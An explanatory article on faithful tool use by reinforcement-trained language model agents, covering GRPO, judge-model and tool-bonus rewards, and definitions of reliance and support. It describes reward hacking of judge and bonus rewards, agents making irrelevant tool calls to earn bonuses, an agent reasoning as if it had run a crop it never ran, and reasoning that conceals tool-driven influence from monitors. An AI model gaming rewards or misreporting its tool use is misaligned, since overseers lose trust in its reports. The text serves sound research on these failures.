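# Faithful tool use in reinforcement-trained language model agents, and the gaming of judge-model rewards

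## Tool-using agents, reinforcement learning and judge models

A language model agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine, an image-cropping program or a code interpreter, as well as write text. The agent decides when to call a tool, receives the result and continues from there. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some of the tool calls learned this way may raise the agent's score without supporting its answers.

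*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision agent that is asked how many colors a flag in a picture has. In one attempt, the agent crops the right part of the picture and answers three. In another, it crops the wrong part, adds an analysis that the paper labels unfaithful, and also answers three. Three is correct, so anyone who checks only the answer will give both attempts the same mark. Such off-target crops are common in open vision agents.

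### What happens in one attempt

A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task: the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer, in order. Hou and colleagues write it as

τ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T)

where x is the input (an image and a question), each a is something the agent produces and each o is what comes back. The agent can produce a stretch of reasoning, a tool call or a final answer, and the final answer ends the trajectory. Only a tool call gets anything back. That return is the tool output: a cropped image, a search result, a program's printout, or an error message if the program crashed.

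In one of their printed trajectories, the agent must choose whether a pair of slippers on a boat is black, red, blue or pink. The image is 2,251 by 1,500 pixels. The agent first writes that the slippers are near the center of the boat and too small to judge at this size. It then writes a short Python program that crops a 200-by-100-pixel rectangle, doubles its size and saves it. A sandbox (a sealed-off environment in which the code can do no damage) runs the program and returns the enlarged crop. The agent writes that the slippers are blue and picks option C. The rectangle covers only about 0.6 percent of the image, which is why a crop might help.

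However, this format doesn't force the final answer to follow from the earlier steps. The model generates the answer from everything in its context, which still includes the original picture, the question and the four options. If the rectangle had landed on another part of the boat, the agent could still have answered "blue", either by making out the slippers in the full picture or by guessing, with a one in four chance of being right.

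Text-based agents have trajectories with the same structure. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) describes each step as a piece of reasoning, a set of tool calls and an observation. The tools can be search engines, calculators or code interpreters.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

Training usually has two stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example trajectories that show how to use the tools. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own trajectories and each one receives a numerical reward based on how good it was. Training shifts the policy (the model's probabilities over what to write next) to make trajectories with higher rewards more likely.

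An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In the best-known recent case, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics, coding and logic problems with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for format, which required putting the reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek deliberately did not constrain the content of the reasoning.

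A process reward is a reward for intermediate steps, which for a tool-using agent are mostly tool calls and their outputs. An outcome reward arrives only at the end and doesn't indicate which steps helped. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives this as its reason for trying process rewards on hard mathematics problems. However, process rewards require someone to define what counts as a good step.

Qian and colleagues compute the reward by rule. Their training data includes a reference tool call for each step, and the reward compares the agent's call with the reference on the tool's name, the parameter names and the parameter values. This gives a score from −3 to 3, with a further point for correct format. If the reference is one call with two parameters, a perfect match earns four points before scaling: one for the tool's name, one for the parameter names and one for each value. An agent that gets only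 one value wrong earns three of the four points, which the formula converts to 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5. The reward is precise and needs no second model, but it ignores the tool's output and what the agent later does with it. It also requires reference calls, and a question about slippers on a boat has no single correct rectangle to use as the reference.

### Why some answers need a judge

Rules work well when there is one right answer in a predictable form. DeepSeek had its model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a marked box so that a program could compare it with the solution. DeepSeek also ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Multiple-choice answers are even easier to check.

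Exact matching stops working if the slippers question has no answer options. "Blue", "they look navy" and "a pair of dark blue slippers" might all deserve full marks, but an exact comparison with the word "blue" accepts only the first. One can add synonyms to the rule, but people phrase the same answer in many ways. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, says that simple accuracy rewards leave little room for unintended optimization, but that rules can fail in corner cases. One remedy it mentions, from ByteDance, is to have a language model evaluate the answers.

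A judge model is a language or vision-language model whose verdict on an answer or a step serves as a reward or a measurement. It typically receives the question and the thing to be judged, often with a reference answer, and returns a score. Hou and colleagues check answers by rule when the correct answer is a number or a category, and use a judge for open-ended questions. A judge can also score a step, for instance by deciding whether an image crop shows the object in question, and their training method relies on this kind of step scoring.

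The drawback is that the reward now comes from a model that makes mistakes, and training will exploit any mistakes that raise the reward. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models (models trained to output a score, and so similar to a prompted judge) for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. It did use them for general requests, where no rule-based reward was available. Even there, *DeepSeek-R1* limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, since using them for longer might lead to hacking. Judging a model's intermediate steps instead of its answers doesn't remove the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model can learn to produce steps that a step-level reward model scores as correct but that are wrong. Hou and colleagues say in their conference slides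 that their own judge-based reward "can still be hacked".

### Group-relative advantage, with four trajectories

A raw reward of 1 is hard to interpret. On an easy question it is nothing special, and on a hard one it may be a triumph. Reinforcement learning therefore compares each reward with a baseline, roughly what one would have expected, and calls the difference the advantage. An older and widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second model, typically about as large as the one in training. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of trajectories for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. For trajectory i in the group,

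Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

With an outcome reward, every token (a word or word fragment) that the model wrote in trajectory i gets the same advantage Aᵢ. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A clip removes the gain from moving a probability too far at once, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference model. Because the advantage depends on how a trajectory compares with others for the same question, developers sample several per question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, *DeepSeek-R1* 16 and *CodeV* eight.

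Four invented trajectories are enough to show what matters for tool use. Suppose an agent attempts one visual question four times and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Trajectory | Crop | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on target | correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| B | off target | correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
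| C | on target | wrong | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| D | none | correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |

The group's mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A and B receive the same advantage because the reward depends only on the answer. The advantage applies to every token, so training strengthens the code in B that cropped the wrong rectangle as much as the code in A that cropped the right one. In C, the agent cropped the right area but misread it, and training weakens the whole attempt, including the correct crop. D did not use the tool and receives the same advantage as A and B.

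Whether to divide by the standard deviation is a separate open question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division introduces a difficulty bias, since questions that the model nearly always gets right (or wrong) have a small standard deviation and so receive inflated advantages. In a group of eight with seven correct answers, the one failure gets −0.875 before division and about −2.65 after it. The proposed fix, described in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to drop the denominator. *CodeV* also uses the plain difference. Dropping the denominator doesn't help with A and B, because equal rewards within a group give equal advantages either way.

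An outcome reward teaches good cropping, but only to the extent that good cropping changes the answers. Hou and colleagues note that group sampling assigns some credit implicitly, because a decisive tool step will tend to get a higher advantage if the better trajectories tend to include it. Before the division, the expected gap in advantage between an on-target and an off-target trajectory in the same group is the difference in how often each leads to a correct answer. If on-target crops lead to correct answers 90 percent of the time and off-target crops 85 percent, the gap is 0.05. The gap may be very small when the agent can make out the object in the full image or guess from the options. In the invented group, the signal favors the off-target crop, which has an advantage of +0.25, while the two on-target crops average −0.25. However, one group of four is a tiny sample, and training uses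 a great many groups.

The agent learns nothing from a question so easy that every attempt is correct. If C had also been correct, for example, all four advantages would have been zero. Hou and colleagues filter out such questions in advance by having the base model answer each one eight times and discarding those it gets right more than 90 percent of the time. On the remaining questions, the reward can separate A from B only if it depends on something other than the answer.

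### Reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, from the proxy, which they optimize because the true reward is unavailable or too expensive. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. More generally, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimize for the measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

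They formally define a proxy and a true reward as hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks the first strictly above the second and the true reward ranks the second strictly above the first. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2), so the two rewards are hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it still omits the kitchen, but no such reversal exists.

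Skalse and colleagues prove that once all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies alike. Nearly any practical reward is therefore hackable, so the result can't predict whether a particular training run will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what developers worry about. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward under some starting policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the starting policy did. For tool use, a looser definition that covers both is useful: reward hacking is raising the measured reward without achieving, or at the expense of, what its designers wanted it to measure.

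Suppose the proxy rewards a correct answer, while the true reward also requires an on-target crop. Trajectories A and B tie on the proxy, and a tie does not meet the formal definition, which requires a reversal. Comparing whole policies can produce one. Suppose one policy always crops off target but is right 90 percent of the time, because it reads most answers from the full image, and another always crops on target and is right 85 percent of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.90 to 0.85, but its true reward is zero, while the second policy's is 0.85.

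## What makes a tool call faithful

Cropping the wrong part of a picture is an obvious defect, but researchers who describe tool use as "faithful" don't all mean the same thing. Hou and colleagues count a trajectory as faithful if at least one crop shows an object that the question is about. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, want the crops to influence the answer and to contain enough information to derive it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, worry about search agents whose reasoning does not causally depend on what the tools return. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another, so it helps to separate five properties:

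- Truthful reporting: the agent claims only calls it made and results the tools returned.
- Relevance: the tool output contains evidence that bears on the question.
- Reliance: the agent's reasoning or answer would change if the tool output were different.
- Support: the tool output gives good grounds for the answer, whether or not the agent used it.
- Necessity: the agent could not have answered as reliably without the call.

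Someone with the full log of a single trajectory can often check truthful reporting, relevance and support. Reliance and necessity depend on what the agent would have done otherwise, so checking them requires more than the log.

Relevance and support are easy to confuse. A crop that shows blue slippers is relevant to a question about their color, but it doesn't support the answer "pink". Papers also use these labels differently. Liu and colleagues' "relevance" score measures support, because a judge checks whether the crops support the agent's answer. For their "sufficiency" score, the judge answers the question from the crops alone, and the crops pass if the judge's answer is correct. Crops can therefore be sufficient even when the agent answered wrongly.

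### Four cases

The table applies the five properties to simple versions of four cases, in all of which the agent reports its calls honestly.

| Case | Truthful reporting | Relevance | Reliance | Support | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent crops open water and answers "blue" from the full picture | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The agent crops the slippers but still answers from the full picture | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
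| The agent knows the answer but adopts a false one from a search result | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The agent remembers the answer and a search confirms it | yes | yes | disputed | yes | depends on its memory |

An agent can also use its tools properly and still misreport what it did. Suppose it finds the right page, uses it, and then claims that a second source agreed, although it never opened one. The page still supports the answer, but the agent's account of how it got there is false. Hou and colleagues found a more basic failure in a vision agent called Thyme, which often reasoned as if it had a cropped image when it had not run the crop.

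An off-target crop rules out relevance and support but not reliance, so this case is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. In the flag example, the agent's analysis of its crop may have had no effect on the answer, or it may have led the agent to the right number by luck.

When the agent ignores a good crop, the log still looks right. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a correct crop doesn't show that the model used it, and they test for use separately by altering the crops. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) notes that people, too, sometimes have good reasons for a belief but don't hold it for those reasons. For example, a juror might hear conclusive evidence of guilt but convict because she dislikes the defendant.

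In the case of the misleading search result, by contrast, the agent uses output that it shouldn't. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models factual questions and rewrote the search results so that a wrong answer fitted naturally into the text. When the wrong answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the agents adopted it 68.0 percent of the time. Some of this is excusable, because people give agents search engines to supply information the models lack. However, the rate was still 56.4 percent on questions that the same model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without a tool. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the doctored results. The problem is not limited to small models. On a subset of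 the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave up 33.3 to 40.0 percent of the answers they had got right without a tool.

It's better to judge whether a page supports an answer by using everything the assessor knows, including that the page is doctored. If support meant only that the output looks convincing, any well-written falsehood would count as support. From the agent's position, a page naming Albert II does give some grounds for saying Albert II, and an agent with no memory of Laika would be blameless. The agents did show some sense of what counts as grounds, since adoption fell to 12.6 percent when the planted answer was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the German chancellor.

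### Why check what you already know?

Suppose an agent gets the question about the first animal in orbit and remembers Laika. It searches anyway, finds a page that names Laika, and answers "Laika". If we delete the page and rerun the agent, it still answers "Laika". By the definition of reliance above, with deletion as the difference, the agent did not rely on the search. Looking up the answer still seems sensible, even though the call looks unnecessary.

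Models can often answer search questions without searching. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model gave exactly the right answer to 36.65 percent of 3,869 questions from search benchmarks with no search at all, while Qwen3-32B did so for 18.58 percent. The experiments used Qwen3-32B to write the final answers because DeepSeek's greater prior knowledge would have made it impossible to tell whether correct answers came from better searching.

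A small invented example shows why checking can pay. Say that an agent's memory is right on 90 percent of questions of a certain kind, its search results are right on 95 percent, and the errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Search right | Search wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right | 855 | 45 |
| Memory wrong | 95 | 5 |

An agent that follows the search whenever it conflicts with memory gets 950 answers right, compared with 900 from memory alone. On 855 of those 950, deleting the search result wouldn't change the answer. The net gain of 50 is the 95 questions on which memory was wrong and the search was right, minus the 45 on which the reverse was true, and the agent can't tell in advance which questions these are. Memory and search agree on at most 860 questions, and both are right on 855, so at least 99.4 percent of the answers they agree on are right. A confirming search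 therefore gives the agent stronger grounds for its answer, even though the answer stays the same.

Whether a tool call is necessary should therefore depend on whether it improves reliability over a class of questions. Someone judging each question separately would call the search unnecessary on the 900 of 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly without it, although searching on all 1,000 halves the error rate. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) do judge tasks separately, labelling a task tool-necessary if the model fails it without tools. This suits their aim of cutting wasted calls, since Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. They also found that a simple classifier could predict the label from the model's internal activations before it wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models (0.5 is chance and 1 is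 perfect). A model may thus carry usable information about when a check would help, even if it calls the tool regardless.

A single success without tools can be luck. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a stricter filter for building search tasks, which keeps a question only if a baseline model fails it in all of several attempts without search. A model with a one in four chance of guessing right on each attempt would fail eight in a row only about 10 percent of the time, so the filter would drop most such questions, even if a search would help with them. It produces clean tasks for teaching search, but it also removes nearly all the cases in which a search confirms what the model knew. Training and testing on these tasks therefore provides little evidence of how an agent handles those cases.

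Failures like the table's 45 bad outcomes also occur in real agents. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that abandoned a correct answer from memory because a search contradicted it, and agents that settled for a plausible guess from memory without verifying it. An agent has to weigh its memory against the search results, because always trusting either one will make it get some answers wrong.

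A model can also partly remember an answer. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models can sometimes recognize an answer among several options when they could not produce it. A search result might then help the model recall it. If the model needs both the result and its memory to answer, deleting the result changes the answer, so the simple test for reliance works.

### Overdetermination

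The simple test fails when memory and search are each enough to produce the answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination and discuss it in connection with the basing relation, which holds between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* illustrates it with a table supported by four corner legs and a center leg, where either the corner legs or the center leg alone would hold the table up. Similarly, a person may have two good reasons for a belief, either of which would have produced it. On the encyclopedia's account, the belief then rests on both, provided the causal links are of the normal kind. By the same reasoning, the agent's answer can rest on both its memory and the page, even though deleting the page alone wouldn't change the answer.

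This is a problem for any definition of reliance based only on what would happen without the output. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of causation of this kind, saw that such dependence is enough for causation but isn't required for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing this, holds back. If A had not fired, B would have, so the death doesn't depend on A. Lewis's solution was to trace a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The bullet in mid-air depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet because B has stood down by then.

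Such a chain is missing when an agent writes "the page confirms that it was Laika" before it answers. That sentence depends on the page, but the answer doesn't depend on the sentence, because the memory in the agent's trained weights remains available until the last word of the answer, whereas B stands down. The case looks more like two assassins who fire at once, and Lewis thought that people have no clear judgments about such cases.

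Lewis also allowed for chance by saying that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. This suits language models because they sample their answers, so one can run an agent 100 times with the page and 100 times without it and compare the answers. If the agent names Laika 97 times without the page and 100 times with it, the difference is too small to show much.

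Kevin McCain's account of basing is more useful here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a belief rests on a set of reasons if each of them is a direct and actual cause of it, and if together they would still produce the belief without any other direct cause. Applying this test to an agent would mean keeping the page it retrieved and removing its memory of the fact. Nobody can cleanly delete one fact from a model, but one can ask about things it can't remember. The hard knowledge tasks of Sun and colleagues, for example, concern fictional entities and invented events. An agent that answers these correctly from what its tools return can use such outputs.

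However, the agent may not have used this page for this question. It may skip its search results whenever it remembers the answer. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer. The lawyer believes his client is innocent because the cards told him so. He then finds a sound argument for it, but only the cards can convince him. Marshall Swain held that the belief also rests on the argument, since the argument would have caused it in the right circumstances without the cards. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced by the example, and held that the lawyer doesn't know his client is innocent if he believes it solely because of the cards. The disposition to use evidence when memory fails may be what matters to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent. But someone auditing a particular answer needs to know what produced it, and for that purpose Goldman's view seems right.

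The choice of replacement matters too. "If the tool output were different" is too loose, because some output would sway nearly any agent. Deleting the output has side effects. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that when a tool returns nothing, models sometimes drop a correct remembered answer for "insufficient information." Replacing the page with one that names Albert II can reveal influence that deletion misses. Yang and colleagues measured the 56.4 percent on questions the models could mostly answer without searching, yet a contradictory result changed the answer more often than not. A careful agent might react to the contradiction by searching again and then stick with Laika, in which case the page affected its next step but not its answer.

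A counterfactual definition of reliance therefore needs several additions. It could run as follows:

An agent's answer relies on a tool output if two conditions hold. First, the output played a part in producing the answer. Second, if the agent's other ways of reaching the answer were blocked, replacing the output with a specified alternative would change the answer, its probability or what the agent does next.

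Experiments can test, at least approximately, whether replacing a tool's output changes the agent's answer. It is much harder to establish whether the agent used the output in a particular case if it also knew the answer without the tool.

### From a correct answer to the tool

People often see a correct answer and a sensible-looking tool call and conclude that the answer rests on the tool. Written out in full, the argument is:

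1. The agent's answer is correct.
2. The agent called a tool suited to the question.
3. The tool returned evidence for the correct answer.
4. The agent would not have reached the correct answer without using that evidence.
5. So the answer rests on the tool output.

Checking only the answer and the type of call establishes premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 fails for the off-target crop because a crop of open water gives no evidence about slippers, even though cropping is the right kind of tool for the question.

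The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which can fail in many ways. The agent may see the object in the full picture, pick the right option by chance or remember the fact. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) describes another possibility, in which a model's internal representations lead straight to the answer and the written steps justify it afterwards. Overdetermination also makes premise 4 false, so the argument fails as a proof, but its conclusion may still be true because the answer does rest partly on the tool.

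A correct answer makes it more likely that the agent used the retrieved evidence, but how much more depends on how often the agent is right without it. Suppose an agent is right 80 percent of the time when it uses the evidence, and that before seeing its answer we think it equally likely that it did or didn't use it. If the agent would otherwise be right 18.58 percent of the time, like Qwen3-32B above, a correct answer raises the probability that it used the evidence to 81 percent. With DeepSeek's 36.65 percent, the probability rises only to 69 percent. On a picture question that the agent can nearly always answer from the full image, a correct answer is almost no evidence that it used the crop.

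A wrong answer doesn't show that the agent ignored its tools, either. The agents that named Albert II were wrong because they followed the search result. In an example from Uppaal and colleagues, a model describes the image accurately and then makes a reasoning mistake.

### Written reasoning and tool outputs

One way to check whether an agent used its tools is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually drove the answer, which is separate from whether the tool call was any good. If an agent writes "the crop is useless, so I'll go by the full picture" and does exactly that, its reasoning is faithful even though the tool call didn't affect the answer. An agent that copies a search result without mentioning it has unfaithful reasoning, although it did rely on the tool. Truthful reporting is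 a weaker requirement than a faithful chain of thought, because it can be checked against the log of calls without knowing what drove the answer.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested how well a model's written reasoning reflects the influence of a tool output. They gave 15 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, scenarios such as a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue about the user's political or other preferences. The same wording of the cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool output. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it.

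On every model, this decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The researchers had written the tool call into the transcript in advance, so the models hadn't chosen to make it. They measured what appeared in the reasoning and did not test whether the reasoning caused the answer. Still, anyone monitoring agents by reading their reasoning should expect to miss more of the influence that comes through tools.

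An agent's answer can also openly contradict its reasoning. Yang and colleagues corrupted the printed output of a code interpreter and examined the cases in which an agent adopted the wrong number. Two Qwen models had mentioned a conflict in 87.9 and 96.0 percent of those cases, respectively, and had written down the correct value in 73.0 and 64.2 percent.

Results like these are one reason to judge tool outputs instead. Hou and colleagues first tried having a judge assess the agent's code and thoughts, but found this brittle and expensive. In their training method, the judge sees the question, the tool output and some metadata, but not the reasoning or code, and decides whether the output provides useful evidence. This question is narrower and easier to check than whether the reasoning is sound. It also gives the agent less opportunity to earn a reward through persuasive writing, because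 the agent writes its own reasoning, while the pixels of the original image determine what a crop shows. Judging written steps is hard. When Uppaal and colleagues compared judge models with human annotators, the judge they chose had a correlation of 0.93 with the humans on which steps described the image, but only 0.69 on whether those descriptions were accurate.

The agent still has some control over the output, since it chooses the rectangle. It has more control with a code interpreter, because a program can print any sentence the agent chooses, including "the slippers are blue". A judge that sees only the question and the output can assess whether the output is relevant, but can't establish whether the agent relied on it.

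Ma and colleagues think the problem is worse for search than for code. With code, they argue, the tool's contribution is directly observable because one can compare a calculated number with the printout, whereas a retrieved passage affects the answer only through the agent's interpretation of it. That difference is real, but a match between the answer and the printout doesn't prove that the agent relied on the tool if it could have done the sum itself. The models that Yang and colleagues tested solved 85.3 percent of the arithmetic problems without any tool.

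## What agents learn when only answers or calls are rewarded

A reward for correct answers alone gives an agent little reason to use its tools well, and sometimes no reason to use them at all. Some developers therefore add a bonus for calling a tool. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained a vision agent that can crop and enlarge parts of a picture, and used this reward for a trajectory τ:

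R(τ) = R_acc(τ) + R_format(τ) + 1[R_acc(τ) > 0] · R_tool(τ)

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second penalizes badly structured output. R_tool is a bonus for cropping at least once. The factor in front of it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, which makes R_tool a correctness-gated bonus. Without that factor, it would be a flat bonus, which rewards a call whether or not the answer is correct. Neither kind of bonus depends on what the crop shows.

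### The four attempts with a bonus

The invented group of four trajectories from earlier shows how the three rewards differ. The bonus is 0.3. Each cell gives the reward, then the advantage before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Trajectory | Crop | Answer | Accuracy only | Flat bonus | Gated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on target | correct | 1.0 (+0.25) | 1.3 (+0.325) | 1.3 (+0.4) |
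| B | off target | correct | 1.0 (+0.25) | 1.3 (+0.325) | 1.3 (+0.4) |
| C | on target | wrong | 0 (−0.75) | 0.3 (−0.675) | 0 (−0.9) |
| D | none | correct | 1.0 (+0.25) | 1.0 (+0.025) | 1.0 (+0.1) |
| Mean reward | | | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.9 |

With the gated bonus, B, whose crop is off target, still earns as much as A, whose crop is on target, and now earns more than D, which reached the same answer without cropping. So the bonus encourages the agent to crop, but not to crop in the right place. C contains a good crop, yet its advantage falls from −0.75 to −0.9.

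The two bonuses differ most on hard questions. If all four answers are wrong, no attempt earns the gated bonus and the agent learns nothing from the group. A flat bonus still rewards every attempt that included a crop. This might keep an agent practicing with the tool early in training, but it also rewards irrelevant crops, such as a patch of sky, on questions the agent can't answer.

In GRPO's original form, shrinking the bonus doesn't weaken the push to call tools on questions that the agent always gets right. Suppose all four answers are correct and two of the attempts include a crop. The rewards are 1.3, 1.3, 1.0 and 1.0, so the advantages are ±0.15, and the agent can learn only to crop. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is also 0.15, and the advantages become ±1. A bonus of 0.01 would also give ±1.

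Zheng and colleagues removed questions that the base model always answered correctly, but other questions become easy as the agent improves during training. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the DeepEyes training and tested the agent during it without the cropping tool. Accuracy without the tool on V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs, rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, so the agent was learning to do without the crops even though it kept making them.

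### The three rewards in practice

Zheng and colleagues compared the three rewards on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open vision-language model that most of these agents are built on. They also used the same questions to train a version that reasoned only in text. The table gives accuracy in percent on V* and on the 4K and 8K versions of HR-Bench, another benchmark of high-resolution images.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
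|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Tools, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Tools, flat bonus | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Tools, gated bonus | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| Text only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |

Without a bonus, the agent soon stopped cropping. With a flat bonus it kept cropping at a low, constant rate, and with the gated bonus it cropped more and more. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a bonus has to be tied to correct answers. But the rewards alone don't explain why the gated bonus led to more cropping, because a flat bonus rewards every call that a gated one does, and others too.

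The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. The agent that stopped cropping scored 53.4 percent on HR-Bench 4K, while the text-only version, which never cropped, scored 75.4. An agent that has only stopped using a tool shouldn't do 22 points worse than one that never had it. Something else probably went wrong in that run, in which case the table overstates the benefit of a bonus. The gated bonus beats the flat one by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, and differences in testing can change a score by more than that. Other groups that tested the finished DeepEyes on V* got lower scores than the original 90.1: Hou and colleagues report 84.8, Zhao and colleagues 85.6, and Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, 84.3.

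Over the last 35 of its 80 training steps, DeepEyes made fewer calls while its accuracy held up. The agent seems to have cut repeated crops on the same question while keeping one crop for nearly every question, which is all that the bonus requires. Zhao and colleagues later found that it called its tool on more than 94 percent of questions, and Wang and colleagues counted an average of 1.0 calls per question on each of three benchmarks. These measurements make it doubtful that the agent had learned to crop only when it needed to, which is how Zheng and colleagues interpret the decline in calls. Many of its crops were also of the wrong place, as the four-trajectory example suggests. Hou and colleagues found that only a little more than half of the correct answers on V* came with a crop of the right object.

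### How agents stop calling tools

The opposite failure is an agent that stops using its tools. When Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples of tool use, it quickly switched to reasoning in text. Its average accuracy still rose from 49.7 to 52.9 percent on reasoning benchmarks and from 62.8 to 67.0 percent on perception benchmarks. A fine-tuned model rewarded only for correct answers eventually drifted to text-only reasoning too, and averaged 51.2 percent on reasoning and 67.5 percent on perception. When they added a judge-based reward for individual tool steps, the agent kept using its tools and averaged 54.2 percent on reasoning and 69.7 percent on perception.

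Their explanation is that, before fine-tuning, attempts in which the model wrote code were correct less often than attempts in which it answered directly, so GRPO favors the direct ones. One can write this out. Let p_call be the share of attempts with a tool call that end in a correct answer, and p_direct the share among attempts without one. Before division by the standard deviation, the expected difference in advantage between calling and not calling is

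- with accuracy only: p_call − p_direct
- with a flat bonus b: p_call + b − p_direct
- with a gated bonus b: (1 + b) · p_call − p_direct

On HR-Bench 8K, Zhao and colleagues' agent began reinforcement learning with an accuracy of 62.4 percent when it could use its tool and 68.8 percent when it couldn't. If the same gap held on its training questions, an accuracy-only reward would favor direct answers by 0.064. A flat bonus of 0.3 would instead favor calling the tool by 0.236, and a gated bonus of 0.3 would favor it by about 0.12. By the end of training, the agent had reached 77.3 percent with the tool and 71.5 percent without it. The tool helped only after the agent had practiced with it, and an agent that stops calling the tool in the first few updates never gets that practice.

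The same formulas show how a bonus produces overuse. With a gated bonus of 0.3, calling the tool earns more expected reward whenever p_call is more than about 77 percent of p_direct. If an agent is right 90 percent of the time without a tool, the bonus will push it to call the tool even if calling lowers its accuracy to 70 percent. A developer can't easily pick a bonus that is large enough to keep the agent calling while it is still bad at using the tool and small enough to be harmless later, because the right size depends on two accuracies that both change during training.

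A gated bonus doesn't reliably stop agents from abandoning tools either. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of their agent, FaithEyes, which writes Python code to crop and edit pictures. Both had a tool reward that depended on the share of calls that ran properly and that a judge found helpful, but one version received it only when the answer was correct. In this gated version, the share of calls that failed to execute spiked twice, peaking at roughly 18 percent. The average number of calls then dropped toward zero and never recovered. In the other version, failures stayed low and calls settled at about one per question.

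Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to hard questions. If the agent can't answer a question, it gets no tool reward however well it uses the tool, so nothing in the reward discourages broken code. Their tool reward had a weight of 0.2, so on a question that the agent gets right one time in ten, a perfect call earns 0.02 on average if the reward is gated on a correct answer and 0.2 if it isn't. In a group where every answer is wrong, the gated tool reward is zero whether or not the code crashes.

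This explains the missing restraint but not the fall in calls. Calls may fall because broken code makes answers worse. An agent whose program crashes has less information to work with and has used up part of its attempt. As crashes become more common, p_call falls, and once it drops below p_direct/1.2, the gated reward favors answering directly.

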